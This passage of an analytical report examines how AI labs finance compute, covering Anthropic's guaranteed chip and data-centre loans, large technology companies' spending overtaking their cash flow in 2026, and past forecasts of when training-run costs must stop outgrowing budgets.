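A1 and A2 lenders get their money back before B lenders receive anything. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, also guarantees the A1 and A2 loans. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The sale money goes to the lenders, and Broadcom then pays A1 and A2 lenders whatever they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

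Suppose Anthropic defaulted with $22 billion of A1 and A2 debt and $3 billion of B debt outstanding. If the racks sold for $15 billion, A1 and A2 lenders would get all of it, Broadcom would pay them the missing $7 billion, and B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $24 billion, A1 and A2 lenders would recover everything without Broadcom's help, and B lenders would get $2 billion of their $3 billion.

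B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders for taking this risk. The difference compensates them both for being repaid after A2 lenders and for having no guarantee, so the guarantee alone is worth at most $660 million a year on $24 billion of A2 debt. Epoch AI puts more weight on B lenders' willingness to lend at all, because they accepted the risk that Anthropic would fail and leave them only the racks to recover their money from.

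If the loans' interest rate averages about 6% and Anthropic repays them in equal instalments over five years, it pays about $8.2 billion a year for equipment that would have cost $34.5 billion up front. A lab with $10 billion a year to spend could buy $10 billion of chips outright or lease about $42 billion of them on these terms. Leasing would give it about four times as much hardware in the first year, when a training run benefits most from new chips.

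The chips also need buildings, and five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The loans range from $1.3 billion for a site at Abernathy to $5.7 billion for one called Meridian Arc. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and lease the capacity to Anthropic. The project companies will repay the lenders from Fluidstack's rent, and Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

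At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% and promised to fund whatever was needed to complete the buildings. Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, with two options to extend it by five years each. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the unpaid rent and take over the lease, or make a final payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. Despite Google's support, the interest rate is higher than on the A2 chip loans, probably because construction can run late and the support has conditions and limits.

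Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' growth in compute. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first of a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs through 2028. The evidence for deals on that scale is weaker. Lenders accepted only $4.5 billion of Anthropic's risk without a guarantee, and similar guarantees for 20 gigawatts could expose Broadcom to losses of several hundred billion dollars. Those losses would come just as Broadcom was losing its chip customers.

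### Whether the largest companies still pay their own way

Google's guarantees, and the data centres that Amazon and Microsoft build for labs, depend on companies that used to fund everything from their own cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that if trends continued, the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It fitted growth curves to their accounts from the second quarter of 2023 onwards, which showed capital expenditure growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. The date moves by up to a quarter either way depending on which period the curves cover.

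Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that the five companies had capital expenditure of $556.9 billion and operating cash flow of $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. This left them $14 billion short, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. Their capital expenditure had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011.

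Free cash flow was worse in the third quarter alone. The table lists each company's free cash flow and the date when it would reach zero under Epoch AI's trends. The quarterly figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉* (2026), another Yicai report.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Projected to reach zero |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | First quarter of 2027 |
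| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

Together, these four companies were about $26 billion short. Oracle had already gone from a surplus to a shortfall before June. The five were only $14 billion short over nine months, so they must still have had a combined surplus in the first half of the year. Their combined shift to a shortfall therefore came close to when Epoch AI expected it. Meta's shift came a year earlier than its own trend implied, and Alphabet's came at least two quarters earlier.

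Both halves of the projection were too optimistic. *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports that the capital expenditure of four large cloud companies rose 108% year on year in the third quarter, while their operating cash flow rose only 10.4%. Wall Street analysts had also underestimated the spending. Their average forecast for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

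Some of the third-quarter shortfall was temporary. Alphabet paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion and built up its stock of TPUs for sale. But late deliveries of outside computing capacity held Microsoft's spending below plan, which made its position look better than it was. Amazon's free cash flow for the 12 months to September fell to −$42.4 billion, from $14.8 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose 29%. Amazon attributes most of the decline to AI.

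These companies can be profitable even when their free cash flow is negative. Amazon's operating income in the third quarter was $28.1 billion, and its cloud division grew faster than it had in nearly five years. The companies pay for chips upfront and earn the money back over several years, so expanding quickly uses up cash even if every data centre eventually makes a profit. The rating agency S&P Global expects six large companies, these five and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

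The five companies can cover the gap for now, but they have already used the easiest way to do so, cutting share buybacks. They reduced these by 83%, to $13.6 billion in nine months, so there is little left to cut. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and $29 billion by borrowing. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first in dollars since 2017, although it still had cash to spare. Meta had more than $82 billion of cash and securities at the end of the quarter.

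Investors have begun to object. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after its results, their largest one-day fall ever, and Meta's fell 7%. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, argues that the AI boom now depends on "the continued kindness of capital markets". That dependence is the main weakness in Epoch AI's optimism about finance. The loans for Anthropic's buildings are attractive partly because Google guarantees them, but Google's parent, Alphabet, is itself raising outside money. If investors lost confidence in AI, they could stop lending to the labs and their guarantors at the same time. They had not done so by the autumn of 2026, and the large sums Alphabet and Microsoft raised suggest that companies of that size could still get finance easily.

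### Why lenders prefer chips to models

Suppose one lab borrows $1 billion to buy chips, and another borrows $1 billion to rent chips for a four-month training run. Both labs fail at the end of the four months. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, the purchased chips are still worth about $900 million, and the first lender can sell or lease them. The second lender has a claim on the trained model, which is worth nothing if the run went badly.

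Even a good model is poor security for a loan. It loses most of its value when a rival releases a better one, which took about three months in GPT-5's case, while chips can be rented out for years. A buyer would also need chips to run the model and engineers who understand it, and competitors may already have copied some of its abilities by training on its outputs. To be repaid while the model is still valuable, a lender would have to collect within months. The lender also couldn't inspect the model before the run, because it wouldn't exist yet.

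Lending against chips also carries risks. Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI collapsed, which would also lower the price of its chips. Selling a gigawatt of TPUs at once would push the price down further, and fewer companies know how to use TPUs than Nvidia's chips. Newer designs could also make them obsolete faster than lenders expect. These risks explain why most of the lenders wanted Broadcom's guarantee. Buildings hold their value longer, especially if they have a large power connection, which is scarce and useful to any company that runs data centres.

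A very large company can get around the problem by borrowing on the strength of its whole business. Buyers of Microsoft's bonds rely on its software and cloud income, so they care little whether the money goes into buildings or a training run. Anthropic can borrow this way on a smaller scale through its $14.8 billion credit line. Beyond such borrowing, a lab has to pay for a run from sales or from shareholders' money. Shareholders accept the risk that a model fails because they share in the profits if it succeeds.

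Debt would therefore pay for data centres, and only indirectly for a run. A four-month run costing $10 billion would fill data centres that cost about $134 billion to build. Lenders might put up most of that, but they would want the lab to sign a lease for about five years, at roughly $30 billion a year. To keep up the payments, the lab would have to fill the same chips with customers' work or further runs for the remaining four years and eight months.

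## How long spending on runs can outgrow the budgets behind it

At recent growth rates, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending on compute would match the capital expenditure of the largest technology companies in under four years. The cost of a single run, starting from $2 billion, would take about ten years to reach that level, but it would exceed the labs' own budgets much sooner. People have made similar calculations since 2018, and growth has slowed since then, long before anyone ran out of money.

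### The arithmetic

The argument has two premises. The cost of the largest runs is growing faster than the budgets that pay for them, and no run can cost more than its budget. A cost that keeps growing faster than its budget eventually catches up with it, so at some point the growth has to slow. The time left is:

years left = ln(budget ÷ cost) ÷ ln(cost growth ÷ budget growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and growth is a yearly factor, so a cost that triples each year has a growth of 3.

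The budget used here is $700 billion, a round figure for the largest technology companies' capital expenditure in 2026, which had reached $557 billion by September. Epoch AI finds that this spending grows about 1.7-fold a year. A $2 billion run is one 350th of the budget. If the cost of runs triples each year, roughly the middle of the published estimates, the run's share of the budget grows by a factor of 3 ÷ 1.7, or 1.76, each year. A run would then cost as much as the whole budget after 10.3 years (ln 350 ÷ ln 1.76, or 5.86 ÷ 0.57). If the cost of runs grows 2.4-fold a year instead, it would take 17 years.

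The labs' total compute spending is much closer to the budget. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter bill comes to $39 billion at an annual rate, for a total of about $90 billion a year. If that total also tripled each year, it would reach the budget in 3.6 years.

| Growth of the budget | $2 billion run catches up | Both would then be | Labs' $90 billion catches up | Both would then be |
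|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold a year | 10.3 years | $167 trillion | 3.6 years | $4.8 trillion |
| 1.23-fold a year | 6.6 years | $2.7 trillion | 2.3 years | $1.1 trillion |
| None | 5.3 years | $700 billion | 1.9 years | $700 billion |

The ten-year figure can't be right, because $167 trillion is more than the world produces in a year. Budgets would have to stop growing 1.7-fold a year long before then. Their growth may slow soon, since capital expenditure has already overtaken the companies' operating cash flow, which has been growing about 1.23-fold a year. If investment grew only at that rate, the labs would reach the limit in little more than two years.

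The calculation compares a year's rent with the full price of equipment that lasts for years. At the rents used earlier, $700 billion of new data centres would bring in only about $260 billion a year. But the labs can also rent what companies built in earlier years. If capital expenditure had always grown 1.7-fold a year and equipment lasted five years, all the equipment in use would have cost about $1.6 trillion and would rent for about $590 billion a year. That is close enough to $700 billion for a rough estimate, although some capital expenditure buys things other than AI chips. Halving the budget would bring the labs' date forward by only 1.2 years.

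A run also has to fit within its own lab's budget. So far this has not slowed the growth in the cost of runs, because labs' compute spending has grown about as fast, three- to fourfold a year. If that spending slowed to 1.7-fold growth a year, the cost of runs could keep tripling annually only if runs took a larger share of it. In OpenAI's 2026 budget, a run's share could rise from the usual $3 billion to a maximum of $10 billion, which would allow about two more years of tripling.

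### Forecasts since 2018

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every three and a half months, or growing about tenfold a year. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long anyone could afford this growth, starting from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that had cost an estimated $10 million, including experiments. After allowing for cheaper chips, Carey calculated that costs were growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company able to spend $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, could keep up for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up for five or six years if it spent $200 billion, or 1% of national output. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend the trend to ten years.

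The trend ended within Carey's limits, but not because of them. It implied a $20 billion run by early 2023, but GPT-4 cost $40 million. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), no run cost more than AlphaGo Zero's for about four years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee in 2018 that he expected the trend to continue for five years. By the end of those five years, it would have required about a thousand times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

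In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the same trend using Google's cloud prices. The trend implied a $450 million run by the end of 2021, a run as expensive as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and one costing more than annual US GDP by June 2026. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might have done so already. Training runs did fall behind the trend. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute implied for 2020. The trend implied a run of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2021, but the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025.

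Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would follow. The compute behind frontier models has still grown about fivefold a year, whereas they expected progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. They also calculated that by the end of 2025 a single model on the old trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They note in the CSET paper that even a tenfold error in the number of chips would move that date by only a year.

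Forecasts based on what companies would be willing to spend came closer. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, predicted in 2020 that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and $100 billion by 2040. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out Cotra's reasoning. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and might borrow 10% to 50% of their market value, which was then close to $1 trillion each. By 2040, one of them could therefore spend hundreds of billions on a project to build a transformative model. The whole project might cost two to ten times as much as its final run, which left about $100 billion for the run.

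Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was somewhat high, since estimates for Grok 4 range from $490 million to $800 million. She became less confident in it in 2022, after technology shares fell. The later part of her forecast now looks cautious. Its rise to $100 billion over 15 years is growth of only 1.36-fold a year, slower than capital expenditure has been growing, so under her forecast, training runs would take up a shrinking share of the budget.

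Other forecasts were too low from the start. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median forecast of $35 million for the compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained in 2024, cost about ten times as much. One team had cited Carey's article and reasoned that if the old trend continued, spending would soon exceed even the biggest companies' budgets. The team was right about that trend, but spending could still grow a lot at a slower rate.

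The best of these forecasts came from Epoch AI in January 2023, when its highest estimate for any run to date was $3.27 million. It expected the most expensive run of 2025 to cost $380 million, with a 90% range of $55 million to $1.5 billion. It also used the formula above, with a budget that doesn't grow, to estimate when a run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US output in 2021. Extending the historical trend gave 2032, but Epoch AI's best guess was 2040 because it expected growth to slow to about 1.6-fold a year.

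*The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports a 2023 warning by Lennart Heim, who researches compute governance, that the hardware cost of one model could in theory exceed US output around the mid-2030s. Heim was arguing that growth must slow, not predicting such a run. It is too early to check the date, but the arithmetic is sound. If a run's cost tripled each year from GPT-4's $40 million, it would reach about $33 trillion, roughly current US output, in 2035. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* extends the 2.4- to 2.6-fold trend to $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, and also finds the result implausible.

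Dario Amodei had inside knowledge but overestimated how fast the cost of training runs would grow. According to The Decoder, he said in 2024 that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that runs in 2025 and 2026 would approach $5 billion or $10 billion. In another interview that year, reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*, he suggested that runs could cost $10 billion or even $100 billion by 2027. GPT-4.5, which was among the models in training in 2024, cost an estimated $370 million. The first $1 billion run may have come only in 2026, and there is no public evidence of a $5 billion run.

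Amodei may have been counting more than the final training run. Epoch AI notes that the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion. His forecast of $10 billion in 2025 was about right for the cost of a leading cluster.

Newer forecasts put the limit a few years away. *Slowdown After 2028* finds that the computing power of frontier training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year, based on the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and the one planned for OpenAI at Abilene in 2026. Since a dollar buys 1.39 times as much computing power each year, spending on each system has to grow about 2.55-fold a year. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, so at that rate one built in 2029 would cost nearly $500 billion. The article concludes that funding can't keep growing this fast beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

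### National output and the great government projects

Cotra assumed that spending on a single run could never exceed about 1% of the annual output of the world's largest economy. She based this on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost a total of 1.7% of one year's output, spread over five years, and Apollo cost 3.6%, spread over its four most expensive years.

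Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, finds that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each took 0.4% of US output in their most expensive years. Lohn and Musser say that Apollo took 2.2% of output a year, but Stine gives 2.2% as Apollo's peak share of federal spending, so they may have confused the two measures. The mistake would hardly affect their forecast, because a trend that doubles every 3.4 months would reach a limit more than five times lower only about eight months sooner.

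According to Epoch AI, the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% would be about $122 billion a year in today's money. It puts NASA's peak, including work unrelated to Apollo, at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. It calculates that spending that much each year on chips for three years would allow a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

At the data-centre costs used earlier, using $732 billion of equipment for 100 days would cost its owner only about $45 billion. Cotra's limit of 1% of US output, or about $330 billion, applies to the cost of the run itself. A four-month run at that cost would need about $4.4 trillion of data centres, or 13% of output. A country or company would probably reach the limit of what it could spend on construction well before a run cost 1% of output.

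A deeper problem with the comparison is that the two government projects did not have to make money. Stine, comparing them with energy research, points out that each had a concrete goal and that the government was the main user of the technology. An AI lab has to sell its model to customers who can choose another one. Funding for both projects also fell quickly after its peak, whereas the cost of training runs has to keep rising for the trend to continue.

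These projects also don't set an upper limit on private investment. Epoch AI puts worldwide capital expenditure on AI in 2026 at about 3% of US output, more than seven times the peak share of either project by Stine's figures. Investors have been willing to spend a larger share than governments did because they expect to get their money back. But AI capital expenditure is spread over many companies and uses, while a single $2 billion run is only 0.006% of US output.

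### Room to grow within the world's compute

Labs can increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows as long as other companies use most of the chips. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. If both labs quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their combined share would grow by a third each year. Starting at 20%, it would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

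Developers would run out of room to grow sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division also kept growing quickly. Together with OpenAI and Anthropic, they probably used just under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five quadrupled their compute each year, they would need all of the world's AI compute by the middle of 2028.

After that, the labs could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Continuing to quadruple would require capital expenditure to more than double every year, even with better chips, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $2 trillion in 2028 and over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop in 2029, because companies could add chips for years without raising their spending, and the chips would keep improving.

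The chip supply may slow at about the same time. In a quickly written blog post from 2026, Dwarkesh Patel breaks the yearly tripling of compute into three factors:

3 ≈ 1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (factory capacity taken from other devices)

AI chips accounted for about 60% of the output of N3, one of the most advanced manufacturing processes, and Patel expects this to reach 86% by the end of 2027. After that, little capacity would be left to shift from phones and computers to AI, so compute would grow only about 1.7-fold a year, through better chips and new factories. If capital expenditure also grew 1.7-fold a year, a dollar would buy no more compute than it did the year before.

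AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* made a similar split, projecting that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share 1.5-fold, so that company's compute would grow 3.4-fold. The world's compute grew more than 2.25-fold in 2025, so the leading companies' growth has so far depended less on gaining share than the forecast assumed.

### Longer waits for larger projects

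Spending could slow even while money and chips are available, because larger projects take longer to build. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a new model and releasing it.

| What the lab has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
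| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Greatly expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times matter because nobody knows what a much larger investment will earn. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next one. As projects grow, investors have to wait longer to see what each increase earns.

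At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have had a $1 trillion cluster around 2030. Epoch AI adjusted for lead times and moved the date to about 2035, which lowers the average growth to about 1.5-fold a year.

OpenAI's spending plan for 2026 shows no sign of this slowdown yet. One reason may be that investors have not always waited for results, as with the loans for Anthropic's data centres. Builders can also work faster than the table suggests, as xAI did when it completed the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be about half as large as it estimates, but is confident that lead times will grow.

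The argument applies to a lab's total compute, so runs could grow for somewhat longer by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI thought labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years this way. Proposed laws to restrict the most powerful models could limit runs before money does.

### Cheaper chips, better methods and a larger economy

Cheaper chips made little difference to the old trend because compute was growing more than elevenfold a year. Lohn and Musser found that if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost of a run would exceed US output only 11 months later. Cheaper chips matter more at today's fivefold growth. If chips stopped improving, the cost of a $2 billion run would grow fivefold a year and reach the $700 billion budget in 5.4 years. If value for money kept improving at the recent rate of 49% a year, it would take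 8.6 years.

But a lab that has $3 billion for a run will usually buy as much compute as it can, so better chips make the run larger rather than cheaper. Compute could also become more expensive. Patel reports that the price of renting chips at short notice rose by more than 40% from its low in February 2026, and that Google pays SpaceX about twice that higher price. He argues that if an H100 could do the work of a software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. At such prices, the cost of runs could keep growing even if their size hardly changed.

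Better training methods let a lab slow its spending growth without slowing its progress as much. Suppose a run's compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so that effective compute, which counts both, grows 15-fold. If spending growth slowed to 1.7-fold a year, cheaper chips would still let compute grow about 2.5-fold, and better methods would bring the growth in effective compute to 7.6-fold. Measured in doublings, progress would slow by only about a quarter. It could slow more if labs also had less compute for the experiments that produce better methods.

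Faster economic growth would let spending on training runs keep growing for only slightly longer. Bruegel (2024), a European economic think tank, cites estimates that AI will contribute between 0.5% and 10% a year to productivity growth, and concludes that the growth in investment is unsustainable without significant gains. Suppose the cost of a run starts at $2 billion and triples each year. It would reach 1% of US output in 4.8 years if the economy grew 3% a year, 5.1 years if it grew 10%, and 6.1 years if it grew 30%. Carey estimated that keeping up with the 2018 trend for more than about a decade would require the economy to grow tenfold or more every year.

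AI companies can grow much faster than the economy by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic's revenue will grow about 11-fold in 2026 and its compute spending about fourfold, so for now the first premise of the argument does not hold if the budget is Anthropic's own revenue. Revenue can't keep growing this fast for long either. If Anthropic's revenue is about $50 billion in 2026 and grows tenfold twice more, it will equal about 15% of current US output. A third tenfold increase would make it larger than all of current US output.
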